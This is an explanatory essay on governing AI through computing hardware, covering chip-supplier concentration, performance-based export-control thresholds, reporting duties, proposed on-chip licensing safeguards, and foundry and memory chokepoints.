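Governments can regulate AI partly through its hardware, and a concentrated supply makes this easier. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, officials can count chips, and only a few companies can make them. The paper also warns that badly designed rules could concentrate power further.

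Such rules are harder to apply when more companies design chips. At the end of 2025, a rule for Nvidia alone would have covered 65% of the computing power in Epoch AI's count. Adding Google would have brought that to 83%, Amazon to 91% and AMD to 97%. Four American companies is still a manageable number, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta are also designing chips. Huawei accounts for most of the remaining 3% and is largely beyond the reach of US rules.

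Export controls adapt most easily, because the US rules for accelerators depend on performance rather than the maker. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been a score of 4,800. The score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the same calculation works for a TPU or an MI355X. But officials have to watch more sellers, and a chip that its designer uses in its own domestic data centers never appears in sales or customs records.

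Reporting rules therefore have to cover owners and users as well as sellers. A government that asked only Nvidia and AMD for their customer lists would have missed most of Google's computing power in 2025. It would have known which cloud companies bought GPUs, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic was using them.

Safeguards inside the chip are the hardest to extend. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposes security features that could, for example, make a chip stop working unless its owner renews a licence. Each designer would have to build these features into its own hardware and software, and buyers who wanted to avoid them would look for the weakest version. Nvidia can enforce a restriction on its customers, but Google would have to enforce one on itself for its in-house chips, so an outside inspector would need access to the design.

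Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and governments already use them to enforce export controls. In October 2024 the research company TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend chips, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had stopped shipments to another Chinese designer, Sophgo, whose order matched the part. In January 2025 the US government told chipmakers to assume that an advanced processor above a certain size fell under its controls unless an approved designer or packager vouched for it. That rule applies to all of a factory's customers, including new designers.

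Memory is a similar point of control, with only three companies to supervise, but the timing of restrictions matters. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the new US restrictions on memory took full effect. Intel's packaging business and any new plants in Texas would add a few more sites to supervise, but they would also make the chip supply less vulnerable to an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan. Many governments would probably consider that worth the extra work.
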